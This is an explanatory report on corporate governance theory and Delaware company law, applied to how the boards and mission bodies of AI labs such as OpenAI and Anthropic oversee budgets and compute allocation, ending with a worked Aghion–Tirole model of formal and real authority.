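# Board oversight and managerial control of resources: corporate governance theory and mission-controlled AI labs

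## Who decides what in a company

Corporate governance is the set of laws, contracts and customs that determine who makes which decisions in a company and who can hold the decision-makers to account. Usually, a board of directors hires the chief executive, approves the main plans and checks the results, while the chief executive and staff draw up those plans and spend the money. This division of roles matters for artificial intelligence because two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given much of the power to choose directors to bodies with a public mission, a nonprofit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Whether choosing directors gives these bodies any say over which research gets staff and computing power depends on which decisions boards make.

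### Shareholders, directors and officers

A shareholder is what economists call a residual claimant, someone with a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its suppliers, staff, lenders and taxes. In a corner shop the residual claimant usually runs the business too, but in a large listed company the two roles are separate. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) credits Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means with first documenting this separation systematically, in 1932, when they found that the top managers of big American corporations often held trivial stakes.

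The agency problem is the risk that someone who decides on another's behalf may serve their own ends. Ma and Shleifer sort the resulting harms into four kinds: slack effort, perks at the shareholders' expense, excessive growth, and self-dealing. Excessive growth bears most directly on resource allocation, the choice of which projects and teams get money, staff and, in an AI lab, computing power. A manager who enjoys running something large has a reason to propose a large budget for it.

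Shareholders have few tools against this. They elect the directors, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. Some major transactions, such as mergers, also need their vote. They cannot tell the company what to build. Even the power to replace directors is weak when thousands of people hold small stakes. In an example from Marks (1998), a shareholder owns 0.01% of a company that would gain $10 million from better management, so the holder's share of the gain would be $1,000. A campaign for the other shareholders' votes costs $100,000, which the company refunds only to a winner. If the chance of winning is 10%, the holder expects to gain $100 and lose $90,000, and so does nothing. The calculation is very different for someone with a large block of shares or a special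 right to elect directors.

Directors sit on the board, usually alongside other jobs, and act by majority vote. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run the company full time. The board typically appoints them, and one person can be both an officer and a director, as many chief executives are. Boards also form committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject. An audit committee, for instance, deals with the outside auditor, and a compensation committee sets executives' pay.

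### One budget, from request to vote

Suppose a team of forty engineers at a software company wants ten more people and $3 million of servers for next year. The team's leader sends the request to the head of the division, who ranks it against five others. The division head strikes out the servers, keeps six of the ten people and submits a single figure for the whole division. The finance department adds up the divisions' figures, finds that the total is more than the company can afford, and sends them back for cuts. The chief executive and a few senior officers settle the remaining disputes, favouring some programmes over others.

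This process produces a draft annual plan, with a total, a figure for each division and a few pages on the largest projects. The directors receive it some days before their meeting, perhaps after a finance committee has reviewed it. They question the chief executive, may ask for changes, and vote. During the year they compare actual spending with the plan. By then six new engineers have started work without any director having discussed them.

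The company is invented and real procedures vary, but the top of the chain follows *Principles of Corporate Governance*, a statement of good practice from Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives. Senior management develops and presents the annual plan and budget, and the board reviews them and monitors how management carries them out. Managers also recommend how to use the company's capital for acquisitions, expansion and payments to shareholders, and the board should have "meaningful input and decisionmaking authority" over these uses. Business Roundtable concedes that the line between oversight and management is "not always precise" and that a crisis may draw directors into operations. The document gives chief executives' view of the proper limits of their own supervisors, so it is better evidence of what executives think is right than of what boards do.

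The engineers' request passed through decisions at three levels, and much confusion about who "controls resources" comes from treating them as one. The highest level is the total budget, which covers how much the company will spend and how much it must raise or borrow to do so. The next is the split among large programmes. The lowest is the daily assignment of people and equipment, down to who works on what this week.

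In an AI lab, the total includes the contracts for data centres and chips, which can commit the company for years. The split among programmes determines how much computing power, or compute, goes to training new models, serving customers and safety research. Daily decisions determine whose experiment runs tonight. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had a regular compute allocation budget, which it reassessed every quarter. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the pain of deciding how to allocate compute inside the company goes up over time.

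A board that meets every month or two can vote on a lab's total resources and, with good information, on how to split them among programmes. It could hardly decide which experiments run each day without becoming a second management team. So a claim that directors "control" a lab's resources may be true only of the total.

### What the law requires

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and Delaware's matters most. Most of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated there, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers. The companies that run OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations too.

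The central rule, section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, is that a corporation's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The phrase "or under the direction of" permits wide delegation. A board may run the business itself or direct others who do, and the section doesn't specify how detailed that direction must be. Section 141(e) makes delegation safer for directors by protecting them when they rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees.

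The same rule would also allow a board to allocate everything itself. The commentary in Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a text for law students, describes the board's power over management as plenary, or complete. Directors could lawfully meet every Monday and assign engineers to projects. They could also give that job to a committee, which in any company formed since July 1996 may consist of one director and use nearly all of the board's powers, except over changes to the bylaws and most matters on which shareholders must vote. A two-person committee could legally rule on every large training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model.

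Companies rarely work like that. The usual division between boards and executives is a practice that is not explained in the statute. The best-known explanation comes from the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, who in 1983 traced the division to the agency problem.

Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, provided that most of them had no conflicting interest in it. *The Delaware Way*, the state of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, states that directors must critically read what management gives them but need to consider only information material to the decision, and that courts step in only for gross negligence. William Allen, then Delaware's chief judge for company cases, went further in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996).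 He wrote that a judge who finds a decision "stupid" or even "egregious" still has no ground to hold directors liable if their process was rational or they acted in a good-faith effort to serve the company. Shareholders therefore have no case merely because they believe the board denied resources to the wrong project.

*Caremark* is better known for its discussion of decisions that never reach the board. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors charged it over payments to doctors that they regarded as kickbacks for referring patients, and the affair cost it about $250 million. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. Allen began by observing that directors give no attention to most of a corporation's decisions. The law requires them to authorize only the most significant acts. The opinion's examples are mergers,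 changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive, and they do not include an annual research budget.

But directors must try in good faith to assure themselves that the company has a reporting system that gives them timely and accurate information about business performance and legal compliance. How detailed the reports should be is again a matter of business judgment. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors need not run a "system of espionage" against employees they have no cause to suspect, but Allen read that ruling narrowly. He set out the reporting duty while approving a settlement and thought it very unlikely that Caremark's directors had breached it, so his statement of it had little effect at the time. The duty became settled law in 2006, when the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard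 in *Stone v. Ritter*.

The law requires a board, at minimum, to authorize the company's largest actions and make sure it is told about the rest. Beyond that, directors may choose how much control to keep, up to full control of every project.

### Companies with a public mission

The default rules assume that shareholders choose the board and that the board works for their benefit. A company can depart from either assumption.

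A public benefit corporation (PBC) departs from the second. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires it to report to its shareholders on that benefit at least every two years. Only shareholders can sue, not the people meant to benefit, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

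*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Delaware Court of Chancery, July 2026) was the first court ruling on the duties of PBC directors. Shareholders sued after a private PBC that needed money agreed to a financing that would raise two other investors' combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must get the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors do not have this single aim, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. It then dismissed the case under a statutory safe harbor that protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

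Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that PBC boards which meet these conditions should have significant protection and flexibility. (Amy Simmerman was one of the lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust.) The dispute was about a sale of control, but the safe harbor covers any decision that involves the balance. An informed and disinterested PBC board would probably have about the same legal protection whether it moved money from products to safety research or the reverse. The PBC form therefore allows directors to favour the mission but does very little to make them do so.

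Other structures change who chooses the directors. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but has no owners to pay it to. A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit that holds enough shares or special rights in a company to pick its board. In Delaware, such a parent has its own governing body, and section 141 applies to that body unless the parent's charter provides otherwise. The parent's wishes do not automatically bind the company it controls. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, states in its non-binding principles of corporate governance that the directors of a controlled company owe loyalty to that company and all its shareholders, not to whoever controls it.

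Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Its trustees hold property to advance a stated aim, whereas the trustees of an ordinary trust hold it for the benefit of particular people. The Trust holds a special class of stock that carries the right to elect directors.

A foundation-owned firm is a business controlled by a foundation that has no owners of its own. One example is the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, in which the Novo Nordisk Foundation has most of the votes. Such firms have existed for generations, so their record is much longer than any AI company's.

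In this report, a "mission body" is any nonprofit, foundation or trust that holds control rights over a company for a stated purpose, and a mission-controlled lab is an AI company where such a body chooses most of the directors. In announcing its trust, Anthropic wrote that it had in effect created "a different kind of stockholder". If that is right, the mission body takes the shareholders' place in the chain and is as far from the budget as they were. Trustees elect directors, directors hire a chief executive, and the chief executive's staff decide who gets the chips. Anthropic also wrote at the launch that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. That leaves open how directors chosen by trustees would vote on a research budget.

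Do boards in practice leave resource allocation to executives, and if so, at which of the three levels? Does the answer change when a mission body chooses the directors?

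## Why agency theory separates approval from proposal

Economists arrived at the division between boards and executives through a longer argument about how managers treat other people's money. Berle and Means worried mainly about theft, and Ma and Shleifer explain that this led Berle and Means to rely on the law because a manager who diverts a dollar of profit into a private account gains the whole dollar, and incentives strong enough to outweigh that gain would be very expensive.

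In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling studied the perks managers take at shareholders' expense. In their model, an entrepreneur sells shares to outsiders and keeps running the firm. An entrepreneur who owns the whole firm bears the full cost of spending $100 on a grander office. After selling 90% of the shares, the entrepreneur bears only $10 of that cost, and the outsiders bear the rest. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares, so the entrepreneur has a selfish reason to accept monitoring and other limits. Agency theory grew from this model.

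The 1976 model is of little use for explaining a company where thousands of people make decisions and hardly any of them own much of it. Fama and Jensen (1983) address that case in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They ask why listed companies, big accounting partnerships, mutual insurers, charities and universities have lasted, even though all of them leave important decisions to people who bear little of the financial result. They assume that, unless a government dictates otherwise, the form of organisation that survives in any activity is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. If so, these organisations must have some fairly cheap way of containing the agency problem.

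### Four steps and two hypotheses

Fama and Jensen explain the separation by dividing each decision into four steps. Initiation means proposing how to use resources, ratification means choosing which proposals go ahead, and implementation means carrying them out. Monitoring means measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly, so a board that reads reports but never lets them affect anyone's pay or position is doing only half of the monitoring. Because the people who propose something usually carry it out as well, Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control.

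They then offer two complementary hypotheses. The first is that an organisation will separate decision management from decision control when the people who manage decisions do not bear the main financial consequences. The second is that when a few people both manage and control decisions, they will also hold most of the residual claims.

The owner of a corner shop illustrates the second hypothesis. She decides what to stock, approves her own idea, puts the goods on the shelf and looks at the till. Nobody checks her, and nobody needs to, because she pays for her mistakes. The arrangement has costs. The shop has to find someone who is both a good shopkeeper and rich enough to own it, and she has much of her wealth in one business, which may make her too cautious. In a small firm these costs are modest. (Fama and Jensen add in a footnote that when outside investors put venture capital into such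 a firm, checks on the entrepreneur's decisions should appear. Most AI labs have taken outside money from early on.)

The owners of a large company cannot decide everything in the same way because much of the knowledge they would need is specific, meaning that it is detailed and costly to pass to someone else. Fama and Jensen call an organisation of any size complex if such knowledge is spread among many people. A research university is complex even when it has few staff and little money, because each department knows things that the others and the administration do not. A mutual fund can hold billions and still be simple, since one or two people may have all the relevant information.

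A complex organisation benefits from letting the people with the relevant knowledge propose and carry out decisions. But those people may then serve their own interests, so somebody else should approve their proposals and check the results. The approver needs some knowledge, but much less than the proposer. Fama and Jensen therefore expect decision control to spread downward through the organisation as well, with managers at each level ratifying and monitoring the work of those below. One person can manage some decisions and control others, but nobody should have exclusive rights to do both for the same decision.

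People who work together learn with little effort who is careful and who is bluffing, and this informal knowledge supports the formal hierarchy. Fama and Jensen call its use mutual monitoring. A board of directors, trustees or managing partners sits at the top of the hierarchy and always has the power to hire, fire and pay the top managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions. Fama and Jensen think it matters that the board is a group, because this makes collusion harder between the people at the top who propose decisions and the people who approve them.

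Listed companies also have two outside checks. The share price provides a continuous public estimate of what the managers' decisions are worth. If the managers and the board both fail, an outsider can buy the shares, or win the shareholders' votes, and replace them. Because outsiders have this last resort, Fama and Jensen think a company can safely let its own executives, who know the most, be the most influential board members. Outside directors settle disagreements among the executives and handle matters where executives have an obvious conflict of interest, such as their own pay. Most of these directors are managers elsewhere whose careers depend on a reputation for good judgment, which a takeover would damage.

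The theory explains a great deal with few assumptions, but the 1983 paper offers little evidence for it by current standards. Fama and Jensen describe several kinds of organisation and point out that each has a hierarchy with a board on top. They give no statistics on who proposes and who approves. They also write that effective control implies separation "almost by definition", which makes the main hypothesis hard to refute. If a chief executive both proposes and approves, they can reply that the company has poor control and will eventually suffer for it.

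Fama and Jensen have boards ratify important decisions but give no rule for telling which decisions are important. An AI lab's total budget surely qualifies and the daily assignment of chips surely does not, but the split among programmes is harder to classify. The theory suggests only that the more specific knowledge a choice requires, the lower in the organisation it should be made.

### A request for computing power

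Suppose the alignment team at an AI lab, the researchers who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has a method for detecting deception in small models. The team wants 2,000 chips for three months to test whether it works on large ones.

The team's leader initiates the decision by writing the proposal. She knows which earlier runs failed and why, how strong the early results really are, and how far she could shrink the test before it became worthless. Fama and Jensen would call this specific knowledge, because explaining it to a director might take several days and the director would need some training in the field first.

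The head of research handles ratification. He understands the proposal less well than she does, but he can compare it with a dozen others, which she cannot. He also has reason to check for padding, since having more chips gives a team prestige and helps it recruit better people. He grants 1,200 chips. The team then runs the experiment, which is implementation. Afterwards the head of research checks the results and whether the team used the chips for the stated purpose, and he considers this when he decides on promotions and the next round of requests. By then, engineers on neighbouring teams may have told him that the runs were sloppy.

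When the head of research approves the alignment team's request, it becomes part of the research portfolio. He controls the request but manages the portfolio, which means he draws it up, argues for it and carries it out. If his bonus depends on the next product, he may favor product work, so the chief executive has to check him. By the time the chief executive's plan reaches the board, the 1,200 chips are part of a figure for safety research, or perhaps for research in general. The directors ratify the plan and judge the chief executive by its results.

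On this account, either of two changes would make things worse. If the alignment team had its own pool of chips and nobody reviewed how it used them, the same people would both manage and control decisions about their use. If directors chose the experiments themselves, they would be choosing without the specific knowledge, and because they are at the top, nobody inside the company could check them.

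The example also exposes a weak point, since no step in the process would have brought the request to the board if the head of research had rejected it. Fama and Jensen partly anticipate this. They expect boards to seek information about top managers from the managers below them, and they want executives on the board to be protected from reprisals by their colleagues. But a director who learns of a rejected proposal this way can still only question the people who rejected it, unless the board is ready to propose projects itself. Later work used formal models to study how much power someone has who can only say yes or no. The best-known model, by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, separates the right to decide from effective control over the decision.

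### Organisations without owners

Fama and Jensen also apply their hypothesis to nonprofits, and their argument starts with donors. People who give money for a purpose do not want it to become somebody's profit, and it would be hard to write a contract between donors and shareholders that prevented this. A nonprofit avoids the conflict by having no residual claimants. But its staff can still waste or pocket the donations, and they bear little of the loss if they do. Fama and Jensen therefore predict the same separation as in a company, even in organisations so small that it would otherwise be more efficient to let one person decide everything. In a small theatre or dance company, for example, the artistic director typically picks the performers, judges their work and makes the main decisions, but a board chooses and evaluates the artistic director.

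Listed companies can tolerate boards dominated by executives because, as a last resort, someone can buy the shares and throw out the managers. Nonprofits have no shares to buy, so a board of executives and outsiders they had picked would give donors little assurance. Fama and Jensen accordingly observe that nonprofit boards have few if any insiders as voting members. Existing members often approve new ones. Most members are substantial donors who serve without pay, and there is usually an unspoken condition that they be willing to keep giving money or time. To other donors, this is evidence that the members take the job seriously.

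The trustees of private universities are mainly donors, not experts in teaching or research, so they rely on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees, and on reviews by scholars at other institutions. Deans, department heads and presidents usually serve fixed terms. When a term ends, the university follows formal rules to choose a search committee, which conducts an evaluation. Universities set out much of this in their charters or bylaws, whereas companies would leave it to custom. Fama and Jensen argue that this formality helps trustees who lack specialised knowledge and reassures donors that strong internal control makes up for the absence of takeovers.

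Among the organisations in their paper, the research university is probably the closest to an AI lab controlled by a nonprofit or a trust. A faculty senate's report can reach the trustees without passing through the president's staff. Trustees who learned about research only from the president would have the formal right to ratify decisions but little information for judging them.

Fama and Jensen note one exception, the Roman Catholic Church, which depends on donations but has no board of important donors with effective rights of control. Its parish councils only advise, and the clerical hierarchy allocates the resources. Fama and Jensen argue that the terms of a priest's service partly substitute for a board. Celibacy removes the conflict between a family's material interests and the donors' interests. A priest also accepts training that is of little use outside the Church in return for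 a living for life, so his fortunes depend on the institution's survival. They predict that if the Church lets its priests marry, it will need other safeguards, such as lay councils with power over resources, which Protestant and Jewish congregations already have.

The argument is ingenious, but it weakens the theory somewhat. If vows can substitute for a board, an organisation without separate control counts against the hypothesis only when no one can find a substitute. The argument also suggests checking whether staff at an AI lab who profess a strong commitment to the mission have given anything up for it. Researchers with valuable shares and many job offers have made no sacrifice comparable to that of a priest, who gives up a family and a career elsewhere.

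### Whether directors know enough to control anything

Twelve years before Fama and Jensen put the board at the top of their system, Myles Mace's *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) portrayed American directors as mostly passive. Mace concluded from interviews with executives and directors that boards mainly advised the chief executive. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, similarly describe the typical board of the 1950s and 1960s as part of the chief executive's team, made up of other officers, personal confidants, and people from the company's law firm or bank. When the Penn Central railway company went bankrupt, its directors had not known how much trouble the business was in.

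If that is how boards are, then the separation at the top is only formal. Fama and Jensen answer that an executive who seems to dominate has usually just learned to work well with the system of control, and that the financial press regularly reports boards removing such people. Where one executive really does propose and approve, they expect the company to lose out to competitors. This is hard to test, because a board that never objects could be a healthy one with a good chief executive or the board of a company in slow decline, and the two may look alike for years. Jensen himself grew less confident, and by 1986, as Ma and Shleifer recount, he thought boards tended to serve incumbent managers instead of disciplining them. He looked to debt, which forces managers to pay out cash they might otherwise spend on growth.

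Melvin Eisenberg drew a different lesson from passive boards. According to Gilson and Gordon, his book *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976) set out the model of the monitoring board, whose main task is to judge the managers' performance. Its directors should have no economic ties to the company that would give the chief executive power over them. Eisenberg largely agrees with Fama and Jensen on the board's job but not on who should do it, since Fama and Jensen thought it natural for executives to be the most influential directors.

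Boards moved in the direction Eisenberg favoured. J.P. Morgan had 24 directors in 1975. By 2002 its successor, JPMorgan Chase, had 11 or 12, and eventually all of them except the chief executive were independent. This change is consistent with Fama and Jensen's argument, because companies learned during those years to fend off hostile bids, and a weaker takeover threat is a reason to have fewer insiders. But Gilson and Gordon also give less flattering reasons. Chief executives found that courts were more willing to uphold a takeover defence if independent directors had approved it, and Congress and the stock exchanges later made independence compulsory.

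Independent directors have fewer conflicts of interest but less knowledge. Gilson and Gordon call them thinly informed, under-resourced and "boundedly motivated". Management largely shapes the board's agenda and selects the information directors receive. The directors' main source of information outside management is the share price, so they use it to judge management. The companies they oversee have also grown. Between 1976 and 2017, the net revenue of JPMorgan and its successor rose from $1.8 billion to $99.6 billion and its staff from about 9,700 to about 252,500, while the number of directors fell by half. In the "London Whale" affair, the bank lost $6.2 billion on trades that were supposed to reduce its risks.

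Gilson and Gordon's remedy borrows from private equity firms, which buy companies, run them for some years and sell them. The board of a company owned by such a firm rarely has more than six members. It may meet weekly, and the firm's staff spend thousands of hours a year on monitoring. Gilson and Gordon propose that listed companies add a few directors of a new kind to their existing boards. These directors would form a strategy review committee and have an office of analysts inside the company. They would be paid mostly in long-term stock and serve for a limited term, to make them less likely to fall under management's influence. The scheme would be optional because it is expensive and because well-informed directors will sometimes disagree with management.

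This plan is the most serious attempt to give a board real knowledge of the company without having it run the company. Formally, the new directors would still only ratify and monitor. In practice, they could start helping to form proposals, and would then no longer be detached judges of them. The private equity directors who inspired the plan often deal with the chief executive and the executives below, and they concern themselves with the details of how management forms its strategy.

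Better information can also help boards only up to a point. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) argue in *Board Overload* that boards lack shared time most of all. A typical American board has about ten members and meets about eight times a year, and neither figure has changed much while regulators have added duties on subjects from money laundering to cybersecurity. Experts on the board can digest a technical subject faster, but they are poorly placed to decide whether it matters more than others, and their overloaded colleagues tend to defer to them. Committees have a similar drawback. At SolarWinds, a software supplier to several government agencies, a board committee did not raise cybersecurity with the full board for more than two years before a major breach.

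Shapira and colleagues argue that meeting every two weeks would not solve this either, because the directors would turn into a shadow management team. Practitioners sum up the directors' proper role as "noses in, fingers out". Shapira and colleagues' evidence comes from data on board meetings, surveys and a small number of interviews with directors, and it is stronger on how little time boards have than on what they would do with more. It is also compatible with part of Gilson and Gordon's plan. A committee with its own analysts can find out things between meetings that the full board would never learn, but it cannot make the other directors find time to discuss them.

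### Whether control is the board's main job

Other critics accept that boards could control managers but doubt that boards exist to do so. Stewardship theory assumes that managers are trustworthy and identify with the organisation. If that is right, separate approval takes time and achieves little. Under agency theory, the chief executive should not also chair the board, whereas under stewardship theory the posts should be combined. Donaldson and Davis tested this difference in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory*. Their results on shareholder returns did not support agency theory and gave some support to stewardship theory.

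An AI lab that recruits people for their belief in its mission may attract stewards, but sincere people disagree about what a mission requires, and each may be a faithful steward of a different version of it. Those who choose the directors also cannot easily tell a steward from someone who has learned to talk like one. The test concerned only who chairs the board. A board whose chair is also the chief executive can still refuse a budget, so the result is evidence against agency theorists' advice to separate those two roles, but it does not test the separation of proposal from approval.

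Resource dependence theory starts from a company's need for things it does not control, such as capital, contacts and expertise, and treats directors as a way of getting them. "Resources" here means what directors bring in from outside, not what the company allocates among projects. In *Boards of Directors and Firm Performance*, Hillman and Dalziel (2003) combine this view with agency theory. They argue that boards both monitor and provide resources, and that "board capital" affects how well a board does each. For example, a former regulator can provide useful contacts and also spot a misleading compliance report. Fama and Jensen had already allowed for some of this, since they expected companies to recruit outside directors who knew about finance, law or technology.

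The theories conflict when one director both proposes and approves a decision. A director who suggested a partnership in March and votes on it in June is ratifying an idea that is partly their own. On Fama and Jensen's account that is a real drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one. Nicholson and Kiel, in *Can Directors Impact Performance?*, compared agency, stewardship and resource dependence theory against seven companies and found that each could explain a particular case but none could explain the general pattern. Seven cases are limited evidence, but they make it unwise to expect one theory to fit every AI lab.

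*A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) offers the most ambitious rival to agency theory because it changes the answer to whom the board serves. Suppose two researchers want to develop a drug together. Each must put in years of work that will be worthless if the venture fails, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards how much each contributed to its success. If they agree on the shares in advance, each is tempted to slack. If they decide later, they will waste the gains in haggling. If one of them takes control, the other has reason to fear exploitation and will hold back.

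Blair and Stout's solution, adapted from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, is for both to hand control to an outsider who has made no such investment. They mention that teams of Chinese labourers who pulled boats upriver used to hire someone to whip any member who flagged. In a public corporation, the board plays the outsider's role. Shareholders, executives, employees and sometimes creditors have all sunk something into the company, and the board keeps each of them content enough to stay. This explains why the law gives shareholders so little power over directors, which is awkward for agency theory because directors are supposed to be the shareholders' agents.

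Blair and Stout concede that the board in their model makes the agency problem worse, because its members have little at stake. They think the arrangement can still be worthwhile. Even if a lazy board wastes half of the team's surplus, team members may be better off than under an arrangement that nobody dares to invest in. Blair and Stout also say that directors do not run the company day to day. People lower down make most decisions, and the prospect of an appeal to a distant and possibly ill-informed board gives them a reason to settle their own disputes. If a lab's heads of research and product were fighting over chips, Blair and Stout would expect them to reach a deal, with the directors as a last resort. Their account of who proposes and who approves is therefore closer to Fama and Jensen's than it first seems.

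Bratton (2021), in *Team Production Revisited*, finds that the model still describes corporations well, although shareholders have become much more powerful since 1999. It is doubtful that the model applies to mission-controlled labs, because Blair and Stout limit it mainly to public corporations with dispersed shareholders. They class a company that a single shareholder or group effectively controls with private firms, even if the public holds some of its stock. A lab where one nonprofit or trust chooses most of the directors resembles such a company. On the other hand, a trust with no stake in the profits is rather like the outsider to whom the two drug researchers hand control. But the outsider's job is to keep the team together for the team's benefit, while a mission body has its own purpose and might have to disappoint the whole team to serve it.

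### Five predictions for a mission-controlled lab

None of these authors wrote about mission-controlled labs, which are neither nonprofits in Fama and Jensen's sense nor ordinary companies. The 1983 paper comes closest in a passing remark about companies with only one or a few residual claimants, who can ratify and monitor the main decisions themselves. A mission body has similarly concentrated power, but it is supposed to use it for a purpose rather than for its own return. Applying the theory to these labs therefore takes some inference, and some of the following predictions need more of it than others.

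1. The mission body appoints, approves and monitors. Fama and Jensen assign these powers to the board at the top of any organisation whose decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences. Putting the mission body in that place is an inference, and a fairly loose one. It may elect the company's directors and leave approval and monitoring to them, in which case all it does itself is appoint.

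2. Executives propose and run the research portfolio. This is Fama and Jensen's own prediction, and it follows from specific knowledge. Evidence against it would be directors or trustees who regularly started projects or chose among teams. A vote on the total budget, or a refusal of one large training run, would be consistent with it.

3. Nonprofit or trust control leaves this division in place. For nonprofits the claim is Fama and Jensen's, and they make it explicitly. Extending it to a company under a nonprofit or a trust is an inference. The prediction concerns who proposes and who approves, so it allows for a board that approves different things because of the mission, and for executives who propose different things because they expect it to.

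4. Few insiders and formal procedures make up for missing market discipline. Fama and Jensen observe the shortage of voting insiders in nonprofits generally, and the more formal procedures in complex ones such as universities. It is an inference that AI labs will follow suit. A lab's investors do exert some discipline of their own, but they exert it on behalf of their returns.

5. Monitoring is weaker because no price measures the mission. This is an inference from Fama and Jensen's account of the stock market and from Gilson and Gordon's point that directors lean on the share price because they have little else. Fama and Jensen do not go so far, since they expect stronger internal control to compensate. The fourth and fifth predictions therefore pull against each other: if the formal procedures work well enough, monitoring need not be weaker at all. A lab's directors also face a complication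 that university trustees do not. The company's market value gives them a precise and constantly updated measure of financial success, and they have nothing comparable for the mission.

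## What formal models say about a board that can only approve or refuse

Fama and Jensen give the board the right to ratify proposals but say little about how much influence that right confers. It may confer very little if the directors cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, or if refusing a mediocre proposal would leave them with something worse. Economists have modelled both problems. Most of their models crudely treat the board as a single person making a single choice, but they show fairly clearly where a board's influence comes from and what would take it away.

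### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues that a superior who could always overrule a subordinate will often not do so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Its examples include a board and its management.

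In their model, a board and an executive must choose one project out of several, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates them. At least one is so bad that neither side would pick blindly, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. Six symbols describe the rest:

- E is the probability that the board learns what every project is worth. The board raises E by spending time and effort, at a cost C(E).
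- e is the probability that the executive learns the same thing, at a cost c(e).
- B is what the board gains from the project it likes best.
- b is what the executive gains from the project the executive likes best, such as prestige, experience or an easier job.
- α is the fraction of B that the board can expect if the executive's favourite goes ahead.
- β is the fraction of b that the executive can expect if the board's favourite goes ahead.

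α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. In the simplest version they are equal, and each is the chance that both sides like the same project best.

With probability E, the board knows what the projects are worth and picks its favourite. It gets B and the executive gets βb. With probability 1 − E the board does not know. If the executive does, which happens with probability e, the executive proposes a favourite and the board approves it, because αB is better than the zero it would get by refusing. If neither knows, nothing happens. Adding up these cases gives:

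Board's payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)

Executive's payoff = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

When the board approves a proposal it does not understand, the executive has real authority, even though the board keeps all the formal authority. The directors are doing the best they can with what they know, and nobody has deceived or intimidated them.

The executive's effort matters only when the board does not know the answer, since an informed board does not need a recommendation. An extra unit of effort is therefore worth (1 − E)b to the executive, who increases effort until this equals the extra cost. As a result, the executive investigates less when the board is more likely to find the answer itself.

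### When closer involvement pays

Suppose that B = 1 and that the executive's cost of effort is (9/16)be². The marginal cost of effort is then (9/8)be, and setting this equal to (1 − E)b gives e = (8/9)(1 − E). If the board knows the answer one time in ten (E = 0.1), the executive knows it eight times in ten (e = 0.8). If the board raises E to 0.5, e falls to 0.44.

Before subtracting its own costs, a board with α = 0.5 gets 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.46 when it is mostly ignorant and 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.44 × 0.5) = 0.61 when it is better informed. With α = 0.9, the same calculations give 0.75 and 0.70, so the board does worse by learning more. The board does equally well at either level of involvement when α is about 0.8.

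| Board's chance of knowing (E) | Executive's chance of knowing (e) | Board's payoff if α = 0.5 | Board's payoff if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The last column falls and then rises. On these numbers, a board that largely agrees with its executive would need to know the answer more than three times in four to do better than a board that knew nothing. Between those two levels, the directors know enough to discourage the executive but too little to replace the executive's work. A part-time board could hardly reach a 0.9 chance of knowing the answer to a technical question, and the table leaves out the effort of trying. A different cost function would change the figures and move the turning point.

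So closer involvement helps when interests diverge and can be a net loss when they agree. But directors cannot easily promise to stay out. With α = 0.9 and the executive's effort fixed at e = 0.8, the board still gains from knowing more, because an informed board gets 1 and an uninformed one gets 0.72 on average. The directors will therefore be tempted to investigate, and an executive who expects this will do less work beforehand.

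Being too busy to interfere partly solves the problem. Aghion and Tirole show that the best arrangement gives a superior somewhat more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. They note that choosing to spend her time on something else, such as golf, would not work, because she could return to supervising whenever she liked. Shapira and colleagues regard overloaded boards as a defect, but in this model overload is useful, at least where α is high. A superior can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters, but this takes time.

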